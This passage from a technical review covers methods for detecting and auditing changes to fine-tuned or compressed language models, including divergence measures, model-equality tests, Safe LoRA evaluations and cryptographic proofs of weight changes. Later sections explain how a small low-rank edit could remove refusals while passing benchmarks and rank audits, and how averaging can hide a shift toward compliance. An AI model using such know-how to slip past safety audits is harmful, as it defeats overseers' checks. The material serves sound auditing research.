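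Counting flips also misses some changes, such as one wrong answer replacing another. When Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but they gave different answers to 28.7% of the problems. On 17.7% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong. The scoring software can also change the measured accuracy. Changing the rule that extracts the final answer from the text raised one unmodified model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

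Measures based on probabilities can detect a change before it alters any answer. If p and q are the probabilities that the base model and the modified model give to each possible next token, the two common measures are

KL divergence = Σ p log(p/q)
total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|.

Researchers usually average total variation and KL divergence over many positions in a text given to both models. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 60/40 to 55/45, total variation is 0.05 and KL divergence is 0.005. If they change to 50/50, total variation doubles to 0.10, but KL divergence quadruples to 0.020. Two modified models can therefore have the same average KL divergence but different average total variation. A shift to 55/45 at every position and a shift to 50/50 at every fourth position both give an average KL divergence of about 0.005, but the average total variation is 0.05 in the first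 case and 0.025 in the second.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or slightly perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of the copies. Predicting the same share from KL required a conversion factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. The ratio may not hold for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning shifts a model consistently in one direction, while compression and random noise do not.

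At any position in a reply, no group of tokens can gain or lose more probability than the total variation between the original and modified models' next-token distributions. If the total variation is 0.02 at the first token, the chance that the model opens with a typical refusal word has changed by at most 2 percentage points. Averaging over the whole reply can hide a large change at the start. If the first token of a 200-token reply shifts by 0.5 and the rest do not shift at all, the average is only 0.0025, although the model may have gone from refusing to complying. Safety tests should therefore use harmful prompts and report total variation separately for the opening tokens.

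Neither measure shows whether a change improves the model. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, measured KL in 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model. Overall, versions with higher KL had lower benchmark scores, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL had a correlation of 0.00 with scores and 0.94 with the number of flips. The 0.00 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team set the cutoff for this group at the point where the correlation stopped being significant. But a second model showed a similar pattern, which occurs because gains and losses almost balance in versions close to the original.

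When the model's probabilities are not available, a tester can compare samples of its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from both models and calculate

average similarity within the base model's replies + average similarity within the modified model's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Their preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose replies are one word long, and the base model writes "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, while the modified model writes "yes" 90% of the time. Two replies from the base model match with probability 0.5, two from the modified model with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two values and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. Identical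 models would give zero on average. To check whether a result could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the value is at least as large.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected quantization or watermarking with a median probability of 77%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after 42 small updates, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Of the 31 commercial Llama services tested, 11 served something measurably different from Meta's published weights.

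The test compares tokens position by position, so it can miss some differences between models. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" equally often, and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" equally often. Each word is as common at its position in one model's answers as in the other's, so the expected result is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate all distributions. Like McNemar's test, theirs tests for a difference, so it may miss a real one with a small sample and will detect almost any fine-tuning, however harmless, with a large enough sample.

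Other tests can detect a change from very little output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that detects a single step of fine-tuning from the average log-probabilities of one output token. For services that hide probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token, so a tiny change to the model can alter what it writes. Because the testers choose these prompts for their instability, the results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary answers change.

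### Measuring safety on a model that has learned its task

The choice of fine-tuned model can also distort a safety comparison. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies choose their training settings arbitrarily. The original tests of SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, for example, differed in the layers they trained, the learning rate, the harmful questions and the judge. In practice, developers pick the settings that work best on the task, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose measuring safety on the model a developer would deploy.

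They trained LoRA adapters for four small chat models on five datasets, using four combinations of rank and layers, and saved a copy after each of five passes. In four of the datasets, every answer is either right or wrong, so they could select the most accurate copy. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, to classify the replies. The table compares the base models with the most accurate LoRA copies and two choices of Safe LoRA copy. All figures are percentages.

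| Version | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K: accuracy | Harmfulness rate | Qwen3-4B on ARC: accuracy | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.9 | 5.1 | 78.2 | 27.0 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 | 86.9 | 48.7 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 | 85.9 | 5.8 |
| Safe LoRA, least harmful | 49.7 | 2.5 | 84.8 | 4.5 |

The Llama columns support the argument for measuring capability. The least harmful version of Safe LoRA had learned little mathematics, so reporting only its harmfulness rate would make the method look better than it is. The most accurate version scored less than a point below LoRA on accuracy, and its harmfulness rate was less than half of LoRA's.

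The rise from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen may be mostly due to errors by the judge, Llama Guard, rather than a loss of safety. The ARC training data consist of multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, and models trained on them often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although answering "B" doesn't help someone who asks how to make a weapon. Safe LoRA reduced this loss of coherence, so some of its apparent safety gain probably came from producing replies that Llama Guard could assess correctly.

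This case also shows a limit of the proposal, because the Qwen model had learned its task well and selecting for accuracy did not screen out the problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the coherence of the replies to the safety prompts, which they did using perplexity under GPT-2. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the training task, to test the model as its users will use it.

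The choice of prompts and judge could reverse a conclusion even when the replies were coherent. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the base model on one collection of prompts and more harmful on another. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its rate of unsafe replies often fell while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose. In general, harmfulness increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and then declined, so a study that stops early may report damage that a fully trained model would not show. The experiments covered only small models and LoRA, and the reason for the recovery is unknown.

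### Proofs about outputs and proofs about weights

Sampling always leaves some inputs untested. Formal equivalence checking covers every input in a stated range by analyzing the network's structure. For example, suppose the base model computes ReLU(x) and the modified model computes ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 8), for inputs from 0 to 10. A checker splits the range at 8. Below 8 the models are equal, and above it they differ by 0.1(x − 8), which is largest at 10. This proves that the difference never exceeds 0.2, whereas a test on inputs up to 8 would have found no difference.

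The number of cases limits the method. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. Practical tools rule out most combinations early, but they have mostly handled networks with hundreds or a few thousand units. Llama-2-7B has more than 350,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers, and each runs again for every token. It also uses smooth nonlinear functions, which a checker has to enclose between simpler curves, and the resulting bounds loosen with each layer. A silent branch doesn't need this check before training, because its zero output matrix proves equivalence for a network of any size. That proof no longer applies once the branch has been trained.

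A less demanding alternative is to prove something about the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) considers a company that has fine-tuned a public model and wants to keep the result secret, while an auditor wants evidence that the changes stayed within agreed limits. The base model's provider and the company each publish a commitment, a short code that fixes their model's weights without revealing them. The company then proves cryptographically that the difference between the two sets of weights is small, low-rank or sparse (only a few parameters changed).

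The low-rank proof turns each matrix into a polynomial. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank 1 and becomes

1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. The company commits to the factors before the auditor chooses a random point. At X = 2 and Y = 5, both sides give 77. If the true matrix had a 7 instead of the 6, the left side would give 87 and the proof would fail. For realistic matrices and very large numbers, a false claim has less than one chance in 2²⁴³ of passing.

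Shang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA. Producing the proofs took about six minutes and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. The proofs filled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight differences themselves. Every adapted matrix passed the test with a rank limit of 8 and failed it with a limit of 4. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these times and sizes are estimates. Rounding could also be a problem in practice, because merging an adapter into 16-bit weights leaves small errors that are not low-rank, and an exact test would reject them.

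The proof of small size appears weaker than its reported results suggest. It multiplies the weight changes by random signs, adds them up, and checks that 40 such sums all stay below a threshold. In tests, it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size. But with the threshold that Shang and colleagues define, it rejects an update only if at least one sum exceeds about 4.4 times the permitted size, which would happen in only about one in eight proofs for updates of the size tested. Either the prototype used a stricter threshold or the test reliably catches only much larger violations.

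Even a perfect proof of this kind "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves", as Shang and colleagues put it. Suppose a layer represents harmful requests as (1, 0) and ordinary ones as (0, 1), and its refusal score is 4 times the first number. Changing the 4 to −4 is a rank-1 update that alters a single parameter. The score for harmful requests falls from 4 to −4, while the score for ordinary requests stays at 0, so a general benchmark would not detect the change. Real models do not separate requests this cleanly, but the LoRA adapter that Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 80.6%, and it could have passed a rank test because it was low-rank by construction.

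Limiting how much the weights change also limits how much the outputs can change, but for deep networks that limit is usually too loose to be useful. Checking the weights is more informative when the architecture connects them directly to the outputs. With the audio switch of Tonmoy and colleagues, for example, the outputs for text depend only on the frozen weights and the code that runs them. An auditor who can inspect the code then only needs to confirm that those weights have not changed, which can be done by comparing a 32-byte hash of them with the original's.
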